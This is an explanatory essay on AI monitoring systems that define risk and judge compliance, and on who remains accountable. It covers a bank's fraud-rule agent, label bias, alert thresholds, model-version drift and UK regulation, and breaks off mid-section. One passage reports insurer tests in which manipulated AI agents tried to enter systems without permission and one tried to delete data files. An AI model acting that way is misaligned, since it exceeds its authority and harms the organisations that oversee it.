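# Delegating risk definitions and compliance judgements to AI monitoring systems, and who remains accountable

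## What is handed over when software judges risk and compliance

Banks, public agencies and technology companies use software to monitor transactions, people and other software, and to identify cases that look dangerous or unlawful. These systems may flag a card payment as probable fraud, score a loan applicant, or find that an advertisement breaks a disclosure rule. Each output depends on a risk definition, the rule that determines which cases count as risky. Some outputs are also compliance judgements, which are findings about whether a particular case satisfies a rule. For a long time, people wrote the definitions and software applied them. Machine learning models can instead derive a definition from past cases, and agentic AI, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, can now draft the rules as well. Regulators, lawyers and scholars of government worry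 that when a machine's judgement is wrong, it may be unclear who has to answer for it.

### Who defines fraud at one bank

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI for comment. One case study in the guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes an agent that a large, unnamed international bank uses to look for new kinds of fraud. The agent runs around the clock on the bank's payment data. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it rates the severity, examines the context and drafts a detection rule to intercept similar payments. The bank's fraud analytics team must approve every new rule before it takes effect. The FSB says the agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also says the agent helped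 reduce the bank's fraud losses, which were more than 20% lower in the first half of its 2026 financial year than a year earlier.

The bank is almost certainly Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank). Its April announcement (CommBank, 2026) describes the same three-month build, 80 million signals a day and three quarters of the card rules. The bank is more careful than the FSB about the losses, saying that its fraud detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the fall. Two months earlier, in CommBank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026), it had partly credited the scam warnings in its app for a 20% fall in the same half-year. That half-year ended in December 2025, and the bank does not say when the agent began operating. The loss figure is therefore poor evidence of the quality of the agent's rules.

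The three-quarters figure is more revealing because it bears on who decides what fraud is. Criminal law has its own definition, but at a checkout the bank applies a different one, made up of roughly 3,000 rules. In September, CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reported that staff working with the agent had updated most of those rules in recent months, and that the time needed to implement a rule had dropped from days to minutes.

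The fraud team still formally defines fraud, since no rule takes effect without its approval, but the agent that drafts the rules settles much of the definition beforehand, as whoever writes a committee's draft does before the vote. The team can reject a bad rule but can't approve one that nobody has proposed, so it may never consider a pattern the agent misses unless an analyst finds it independently.

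How much the bank has handed over to the agent depends on how often staff reject or rewrite its proposals, a figure that neither the bank nor the FSB gives. If staff send back one in three, the agent is something like a junior analyst. If they send back one in five hundred, either the proposals are excellent or the approval has become a formality, and the approval rate alone cannot show which. The published phrase "contributed to developing or updating" could cover a wholly new rule or a small change to the amount in an old one, and the bank does not say whether the days it saved came from technical work or from review.

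Even comparing AI to a junior analyst may make the arrangement look better than it is. The FSB's draft advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final guidance of October 2026 dropped that advice and warned instead that AI agents "do not reason like humans".

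### Accountability, and what it is not

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in 2007 that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* instead defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

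The definition excludes some practices that often pass for accountability. A company that chooses what to disclose, and when, is not accountable under it, because the company has no obligation. Publishing documents makes a company transparent, which helps, but no particular forum has to examine them. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, yet they often obtain redress.

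Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens replies that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. Bovens's definition seems more useful for monitoring systems, since the looser one would count a firm as accountable for its software even if it only had to report to a regulator and discuss the report, and faced no possible consequences.

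Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call someone to answer. CommBank's announcement ends with an assurance of "clear human accountability for outcomes". As it stands, this is a claim to the virtue. To describe a mechanism, the bank would have to say which human is accountable and to whom.

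To see how accountability differs from related concepts, suppose the fraud agent proposes a rule against bursts of small transfers to new payees, a busy analyst approves it, and the rule then blocks a builder's wage payments to casual workers.

What caused the harm is a question of fact, and software can be part of the answer. The agent drafted the rule, the analyst let it through, and the rule stopped the payments. Finding this out is one step in holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a passage in which the political scientist Johan Olsen lists "assigning causality and responsibility" alongside setting standards for conduct and building the capacity to impose sanctions.

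A person who causes harm is usually morally to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. Perhaps neither the analyst nor anyone else could have foreseen the builder's case. Philosophers call a harm for which nobody meets these conditions a responsibility gap.

Liability is the legal duty to pay, repair or suffer punishment. The bank might owe the builder compensation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Bovens counts fines and civil remedies among the consequences an actor may face, which makes liability one possible result of being held accountable. But either can exist without the other. The bank could compensate the builder automatically without explaining anything to anyone, and an ombudsman with no power to fine could still demand an explanation and get the wages released.

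Whoever is accountable must appear before the ombudsman or the regulator, explain why the bank adopted that rule, take questions and bear the consequences. The agent cannot do this. It can print a rationale, but in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, point out that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with how it reached its output. The bank can retrain the agent or switch it off, but that is a repair, and it is hard to see how the agent would face it as a consequence.

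So accountability cannot pass to the software, but it can either stay with people or lapse. Some of the conduct that needs explaining does pass to the software, along with some of the knowledge needed to explain it. Accountability would lapse if the forum questioned the right person and that person could not answer.

### Five degrees of delegation

People who argue about delegation often have different arrangements in mind. The list below orders them by how much of the risk definition the software supplies, from least to most.

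1. Software applies a rule that people wrote: a program reports every cash deposit above a sum fixed in law.
2. Software scores each case against a threshold that people set: a payment that scores over 900 out of 1,000 goes to an analyst.
3. Software learns the definition from past cases: a lender trains a model on old loans, and the model picks out businesses likely to miss repayments.
4. Software proposes new rules and people approve them: the fraud agent works in this way.
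5. Software writes, applies and revises rules unaided: the same agent would do so if the bank removed the approval step.

Real systems mix these. A fraud score often comes from a model that learned its definition of fraud, with a threshold that staff chose. A step down the list can also make the result easier to explain. An analyst who approves a written rule can read it and later repeat it to a regulator, whereas nobody at the bank may be able to put a learned definition into words. The fraud agent could therefore leave its bank better able to explain results than an ordinary scoring model would, provided that the rules are legible and the team has time to read them.

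Reed and colleagues argue that the important distinction is between software that analyses and software that acts. They say regulatory responsibility doesn't change as long as a person makes the final decision, though they see a clear risk that the person will at some point start to rubber-stamp the software's output. Fully autonomous software both makes the decision and carries it out. They add that even then the user keeps "goal autonomy", the choice of what to pursue, and hands over only "solution autonomy", the choice of means. This is less reassuring for risk monitoring than for most work. If the goal is to stop fraud, the means are rules about what counts as a sign of fraud, and choosing those rules comes close to defining fraud.

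The risk depends on what a flag triggers as well as on who writes the definition, because a flag that lands in an analyst's queue does less damage than one that freezes an account. In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, suggests classing a system's risk by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US government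 term for AI in general.) The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, which is much the same division of labour as at the Australian bank.

Tests at a large life insurer give a reason to keep the approval step. They showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One of the agents tried to delete data files. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights this case study from the FSB's final guidance.

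### Where such systems are in use

Finance uses the widest range of AI monitoring systems. Banks use machine learning to look for money laundering, and some now have generative AI gather evidence on suspicious customers and write up the investigations, so the person making the compliance judgement works from a machine's summary. The FSB reports that authorities have seen fewer false positives (harmless cases flagged) and fewer false negatives (harmful cases missed). Exchanges use AI to detect market abuse in trading data, and some large asset managers use it to check marketing material against the rules.

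Several banks use models to approve or decline credit card and car loan applications. Another of the FSB's cases is a regional bank whose models warn when small firms are running short of cash. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of bad small-business loans at least three months before repayments were in trouble. After it offered help, over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default. The first figure is impressive, but the second is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because healthy firms flagged by mistake would also have avoided default and been counted as successes.

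Some of the judgements are hardly financial. A CommBank model screens the messages people attach to payments, some as small as one cent, for threats and harassment. It flags about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year for intervention, and the bank says it has stopped more than a million abusive messages since 2020.

Outside finance, welfare agencies in several countries have used risk scores to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. AI companies use their own models to screen customers' requests and to check how new models behave before release.

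### Three positions

Many regulators and firms hold that accountability stays with the firm and the managers who chose to use the system. Critics argue that delegation takes accountability away from people regardless of the rules, because it removes the knowledge and control they need to answer for decisions. Reed and colleagues supply much of this argument, although they would still hold the firm primarily responsible. Others accept delegation only if people set its limits, for instance by deciding in advance which actions need human approval, as the FSB's final guidance recommends.

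Much of the disagreement is about whether human reviewers correct the system's judgements or mostly approve them with little scrutiny. There is also the historical question of who, if anyone, was held accountable when automated judgements did serious harm. The three camps also disagree about whether a regulator, a court or an affected customer can reconstruct a past judgement and test the system that produced it.

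## How a monitoring system comes to define what counts as risk

A bank seldom learns for certain which customers were laundering money, so it has few confirmed examples on which to train software. Instead, it uses a substitute, such as past cases that its investigators reported to the authorities, and the software looks for similar payments. Before the system raises its first alert, people have to choose what it should predict, what measurement will stand in for that, which data to leave out, how bad each kind of error is and where to set the threshold for an alert. They also decide how many alerts staff can handle and, later, when to retrain the model and on which cases. Each choice changes what the system treats as risky. Few of these choices look like policy at the time, and firms tend to leave them to data scientists, vendors and budget holders.

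### Labels, proxies and missing data

Each past case in the training data has a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. For a money laundering monitor, the label could record whether a court convicted the customer, an investigator filed a report, or the bank closed the account. Each of these defines laundering differently. Convictions come closest to the legal definition, but they are rare and arrive years late. Reports are plentiful, but they show what made investigators suspicious, so if investigators looked harder at corner shops than at law firms, the model will pick out corner shops.

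Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, observe that banks may have trouble getting well-labelled data, especially for compliance work. The data scientists who build a model therefore tend to use whichever label exists, such as whether an investigator once filed a report. They usually record the label in technical documentation, as a fact about the data. A compliance committee may never have discussed whether that label matches what the bank means by laundering.

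A proxy is a label that stands in for something harder to measure. A well-known example of a bad proxy comes from American health care, where hospitals buy software to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Obermeyer could see why cost was appealing. He told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has" and that many data sets contain it in a form that needs no cleaning.

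But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, and predicting costs was its only stated purpose. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have endorsed cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the numbers come from one product at one academic medical centre,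 so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems, though the mechanism probably does. The software's designers chose cost as the measure of risk, and a hospital manager who had to explain a patient's low score would first have needed to find that out.

Missing data narrow the definition further. The fraud rule that blocked the builder's wage payments used only payment data, in which his payday looks like a thief emptying an account. Linking payroll records to the payments would have distinguished the two. Lawyers often rule out sensitive fields such as ethnicity and record the decision in a memo. Engineers also drop fields that are incomplete or expensive to link, but a line of code may be the only record of that decision.

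### Errors, thresholds and the number of staff

A model of this kind typically gives each case a probability of being illicit, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system raises an alert. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Call the probability p, the cost of flagging a harmless case C_false and the cost of missing an illicit one C_miss. Letting the case through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The two are equal at

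p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

and above that point flagging is cheaper. If a false alert costs 20 and a miss costs 1,980, the best threshold is 20/2,000, or 1%. If someone revises the cost of a miss to 3,980, it falls to 0.5%. The payments and the model are the same as before, yet every payment with a probability between 0.5% and 1% has become suspicious.

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions cost nothing and that staff can review everything above the line. It also doesn't specify whose losses count. A bank can total its fraud refunds, but the harm from laundered money falls mostly on people outside the bank. From the public's point of view, a bank will therefore set C_miss too low if it counts only the fines it expects to pay, and C_false too low if it counts the analyst's time but leaves out the harm to the builder's workers.

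A risk committee could set these two figures and record them in its minutes. More often, probably, an analytics team tries several thresholds and keeps one that produces a manageable number of alerts, without recording how bad it considers either error. The threshold still implies a ratio between the two figures, which an outsider can calculate from the formula. A bank with a 10% threshold is acting as though a miss were nine times as bad as a false alert.

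A hypothetical bank processes 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 1,000 are illicit. It can choose between two alert thresholds, and an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Illicit transactions caught | 600 | 800 |
| Illicit transactions missed | 400 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 4% |
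| Staff hours | 1,667 | 6,667 |

The higher threshold saves 5,000 staff hours and misses 200 more illicit transactions. A bank that picks it has decided that catching one of those transactions is not worth 25 hours of work. Whether that decision is right depends on the costs of false alerts and misses. If a false alert costs 20 and a miss costs 1,980, the lower threshold adds 14,800 false alerts, which cost 296,000, but avoids 200 misses, which would have cost 396,000, so the bank should choose the lower threshold.

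However, the bank may be unable to do this. If each analyst works 140 hours a month, the higher threshold needs 12 analysts and the lower one 48. If the bank employs 12, whoever approved the headcount has more or less chosen the threshold, and therefore the bank's working definition of suspicion, though the choice will be recorded as a budget decision. Hospitals have the same problem with their extra-care programmes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have a limited number of places. Whether a patient counts as high-risk therefore depends partly on how many patients the programme can take.

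### Retraining on the system's own results

Criminals change their methods, so banks retrain their models on recent cases. Suppose the invented bank chose the higher threshold, and its analysts investigated 5,000 transactions and confirmed 600 as illicit. Nobody investigated the other 995,000, so the bank's records list the 400 illicit ones among them as harmless. When engineers retrain the model on those records, it learns to treat transactions like those 400 as harmless and becomes less likely to flag similar ones in future. The bank's figures will also show that the system caught 100% of illicit transactions, because they include only the 600 that analysts confirmed, when the true rate was 60%.

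The FSB's draft guidance warns of this kind of loop, in which biased outcomes generate new data that influence later decisions and entrench the bias. The loop is weaker when people outside the system notice its errors. Cardholders report payments they did not make, which helps correct some of a fraud model's errors. Money laundering has no equivalent customer to report it. In lending, applicants whom a model rejects never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

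Unflagged cases can include many violations. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had left unlabelled but that closely resembled posts it had labelled as harmful. Members of the team read them and judged that 34.6% broke Bluesky's rules. The team had picked these posts as likely misses, and its readers were not professional moderators, so the figure is weak evidence about Bluesky as a whole. But a company that trained a new model on such labels would teach it that all 1,000 posts were acceptable.

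A bank can weaken this feedback loop by investigating a random sample of unflagged cases. This takes analyst time and mostly turns up innocent customers, so it is easy to cut. Engineers usually retrain the system on a schedule and log it as maintenance, although retraining can change the definition of risk as much as a new rule would.

### Written rules that change in the coding

Even when an organisation writes its rules down and has software apply them, someone has to translate the rules into code. In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law, and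 the state took two years to correct it. Another broke Colorado law by cutting off food stamps for people with past drug problems.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and miscalculations. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

Danielle Citron, a legal scholar, used the case in 2008 to argue for what she called "technological due process". In her view, the programmers had in effect made new policy without the authority to do so or the public consultation that a rule change required. They seem not to have intended this, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes erroneous rules in benefits software to mistake or inattention more often than intent. People who lost benefits could not easily tell whether the computer had applied a wrong rule or used wrong facts about their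 case. Citron also thought that a less catastrophic failure might have gone unnoticed, which is more worrying for anyone running a system that seems to work.

In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million over food stamp processing errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state still uses the benefits management system, and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's spending on the current contractor at $30 million to $50 million a year.

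People could eventually find and count Colorado's errors because each was in a table of rules that a lawyer could compare with the statute. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues quote a state agency's more recent claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that claim is accurate, a lawyer may have no such table to check.

### Policies that a language model interprets

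Language models seem to remove the need for translation, because a firm can give one the policy in plain English. Content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove or label, has gone furthest in this direction and supplies the best measurements. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes current moderation systems as encoding policy in definitions and category boundaries that the model has to interpret. OpenAI publishes a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that takes a developer's written policy and a post and returns a label with an explanation. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) argue that putting rules in a prompt cannot fully govern how a model applies them.

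Words such as "harmful", "misleading" and "suspicious" cause trouble because they are open to interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even a reader who settles on emotional harm has to decide how much is enough. A compliance officer who is unsure about a case can ask a colleague or request a ruling, which then becomes guidance that others can dispute. A model typically returns one answer without indicating that another reading was possible.

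People and institutions also settle vague words all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be of any use. But institutions do this through recognisable procedures with identifiable authors, they argue, while a model's choice moves the power to settle the meaning from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy the model. Their argument is conceptual, with illustrations such as an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that a new law had banned for depicting "sex acts". The argument doesn't show how often a model's reading differs from the one the policy's authors would have chosen.

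Majumdar and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They gave several models Bluesky's policy at different levels of detail. With only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than human readers did. Detailed rules about scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and brought the models' verdicts closer to those of the human readers, so a firm does gain some control by writing a fuller policy. Bluesky does not publish the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers used the rules of Hive, the vendor whose software applies six of the platform's nine main labels.

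Even when given the full policy of about 3,000 words and 177 rules, two of the models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, sometimes applied it differently. They agreed on most posts, but where they disagreed, they tended to cite different passages. Gemma would label a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen would pass the same post and cite the exceptions. Neither model was plainly right, since two of the researchers who judged which had made the better decision agreed with each other only a little more often than chance would predict. A firm that chooses between these models is therefore also choosing between interpretations of its own policy, and the people choosing may be comparing price and speed.

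The wording and layout of a prompt can also change a system's judgements. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that restructuring a policy prompt led to different verdicts on the same items, even where overall accuracy appeared similar. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that slight changes of format could produce very different conclusions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, a weakness that someone with a stake in the answer could exploit. An engineer who tidies up a prompt may therefore change the policy without knowing it.

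### When the model changes and the policy does not

The largest recorded shifts come from replacing a model with a newer version. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, using the same form and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers as worth accepting, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12% and human reviewers accepted 31%. Of the 22 papers that both versions rated, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Running either version a second time changed the verdict on only one paper. When Guo told both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap between them grew from 70 to 79 percentage points.

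On a further 57 papers, the two versions ranked the submissions in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but disagreed on what was good enough. The newer version also listed more faults, with a median of 27 per paper against 12. Guo had another model check a sample of these points, and it found that the paper's text supported 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from the newer version's strictness than from error. This is a problem for a monitoring system, because its purpose is to separate acceptable from unacceptable.

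Peer review is a loose sort of judgement, and judgements under a compliance rule with factual criteria might shift less. Some updates also change little: five of the 11 comparisons Guo made between successive generations stayed within 12 points. But Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar effect when 12 models marked student essays. All five version changes in the study shifted how harshly the models marked, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A firm could easily overlook such a shift if it checked only whether a model's scores correlate with human scores. The harshest and most lenient of the 12 models were 219 points apart, yet all of them correlated with human markers about equally well.

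A firm may not even know that its model has changed. Many firms use a model over the internet by sending requests to a named version on the provider's servers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can alter or replace the model behind that name without any sign of it in the response. Judgements can change even when the version is fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a fixed version's moral judgements had changed between June and August, and concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". This drift seems to be smaller than the effect of switching models. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which asked chatbots to rate presidential actions, most of the models tracked for 25 days changed less over that period than they differed from other models on any one day.

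Banks have procedures for approving changes to their own models, though these can fail, as JPMorgan's changed risk model showed in 2012. A provider's new release may not trigger those procedures, because nobody at the bank has changed anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026) makes this point about AI agents and proposes suspending an agent after every new release until the firm revalidates it. Suspending a fraud monitor would mean leaving payments unmonitored or going back to the old version, which may no longer be available. One of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable halfway through, when its provider classed it as outdated.

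An easier precaution is to keep a fixed set of past cases and run each new version on them. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between one version and the next. That share was 68% for the two Claude versions on Guo's 22 papers. The comparison identifies the cases that someone responsible for the policy ought to read, though it cannot show which version was right. The test set can be small. Sunkavalli found that re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest change would have required about 100.

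## The view that accountability stays with the firm and its managers

When an AI monitoring system raises a wrong alert, most financial regulators would question the firm that used it and the managers in charge of that part of the business. They would do so whether the error came from a label that a data scientist chose three years ago or from a new model version that a vendor released last week. Regulators see little new in this, since banks have long paid other companies to run their computers and check their customers' identities. Under a settled rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff may not delegate their own responsibility.

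The argument for treating AI in the same way is mostly about incentives. The firm chose the system, profits from it and can switch it off. If a bank could shed a duty by automating it, it would have most reason to automate the duties it performs worst. Keeping the firm accountable also helps customers. The builder whose wage payments the fraud rule blocked can complain to the bank without first finding out whether the fault lay with its staff, its vendor or the developer of the vendor's model. The bank can then pursue the vendor under their contract. Reed and colleagues describe how FCA rules push firms to write useful contracts by requiring them to make sure that an outsourcing supplier cooperates with the regulator and discloses any development that could seriously affect its work.

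Data protection law also keeps accountability with the firm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the law and be able to show that they do. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing autonomous software is a decision about how to process the data, so an organisation cannot separate the software's acts from its own. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took this view in the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose software had gathered over three billion images of faces. In October 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, repeated that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO*).

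### How a named manager comes to answer

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

The firm assigns each of its most senior roles, which the rules call senior management functions, to a named person whom the regulator must approve. Separate functions cover operations, risk and the reporting of money laundering. The firm then writes a statement of responsibilities for each person, listing the parts of the business they answer for. Each manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in those areas and to stop any that have begun.

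If something goes wrong, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original legislation would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced that provision in 2016. Separate conduct rules require managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. A manager who fails can be fined or banned from the industry.

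A manager can remain accountable even when another company does the technical work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. The move, in 2018, left many customers unable to use their accounts. No AI was involved, but a manager who relies on a vendor's assurances about a fraud model is in a similar position.

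It is less clear which manager is accountable for AI. The FCA and the PRA have declined to create a dedicated role. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it thinks managers who use AI for loan applications, insurance claims or complaints are unlikely to escape accountability by pointing to those two. The regulator could therefore question several managers about a single failure, including one who approved the tool and another who took it over later, and each could blame a colleague.

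Naming individuals has a further advantage over fining the firm. In a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. Sheldon Mills, whom the FCA's board asked to study the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, argues in *The Mills Review* (2026) that personal accountability could restrain this. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the bank, whereas a ban ends the manager's own career. The argument is plausible, but it depends on managers believing that the regulator will act against them.

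### What the FCA has told managers about AI

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need before using it. Witnesses had told the committee that some managers struggled to assess tools whose workings they could not see. Addleshaw Goddard adds that fear of personal liability may have been holding back adoption.

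The FCA had already decided against writing special rules. In June, an FCA official repeated that the regulator would "rely on existing frameworks", according to the trade publication FOW (2026). Some in the industry had objected that holding managers accountable for systems they did not fully understand was unduly burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect that understanding from a senior manager.

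Mills published his review in July after receiving 140 written submissions. He sorts uses of AI by what people still do. He finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well when people use AI as a tool, plan alongside it or choose among its recommendations. Oversight becomes harder when AI prepares actions that a person only authorises, as CommBank's fraud agent does. It is under the most strain when AI acts continuously within set limits and people monitor the results. At that stage, Mills writes, "Accountability remains clear but harder to exercise".

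Yet he warns of a possible gap between what an AI system does and the regulator's ability to identify "a de facto responsible party". It is odd to call accountability clear if the regulator cannot tell who was responsible. Perhaps he means that the statement of responsibilities will always name someone, though that person may have had little actual control over the outcome. That would preserve the legal position without solving the practical problem.

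Mills thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing models and monitoring them in use would help. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that he does not propose a new senior role. No respondent asked him to change how the regime assigns accountability. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to an earlier consultation were similarly content. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm might well prefer a flexible duty it already knows to a stricter one written for AI.

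The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI testing programmes. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says the guidance focuses on the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, on governance and accountability, and on operational resilience. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, while O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlights the risk of depending too heavily on suppliers. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports failings at more than 200 companies and quotes lawyers who expect enforcement to follow.

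Unclear accountability is awkward in an industry where the law makes firms settle in advance who is accountable. Supporters of the regime can answer that firms have neglected its requirements and that the FCA is now catching up with them. Firms may also have named their managers years ago and never worked out what those managers were accountable for once a model did the work.

Opinions differ on whether the Treasury Committee got what it asked for. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. If he is right, managers still have to guess how much testing is enough. The FCA has since published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. In April the FCA also reduced some of the regime's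 paperwork, for example by letting criminal records checks stay valid for six months instead of three. A second phase of reform could alter the senior roles if Parliament changes the law.

### Hong Kong and the Financial Stability Board

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, takes much the same view. It has held since 2019 that boards and senior management are accountable for what their AI applications do. In October 2026 it issued a new framework based on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026).

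The FSB's final report, from the same month, contains 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Hodge (2026) writes in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 ‘sound practices’* that financial institutions "should consider" them. The FSB cannot fine or license anyone, so a bank that ignores the practices faces consequences only if its own regulator adopts them. In Bovens's terms, the FSB is not a forum that can call a bank to answer for its conduct.

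### When producing the score is the decision

The outsourcing rule assumes that the firm decides and the vendor only helps. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which the vendor's output largely determined the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

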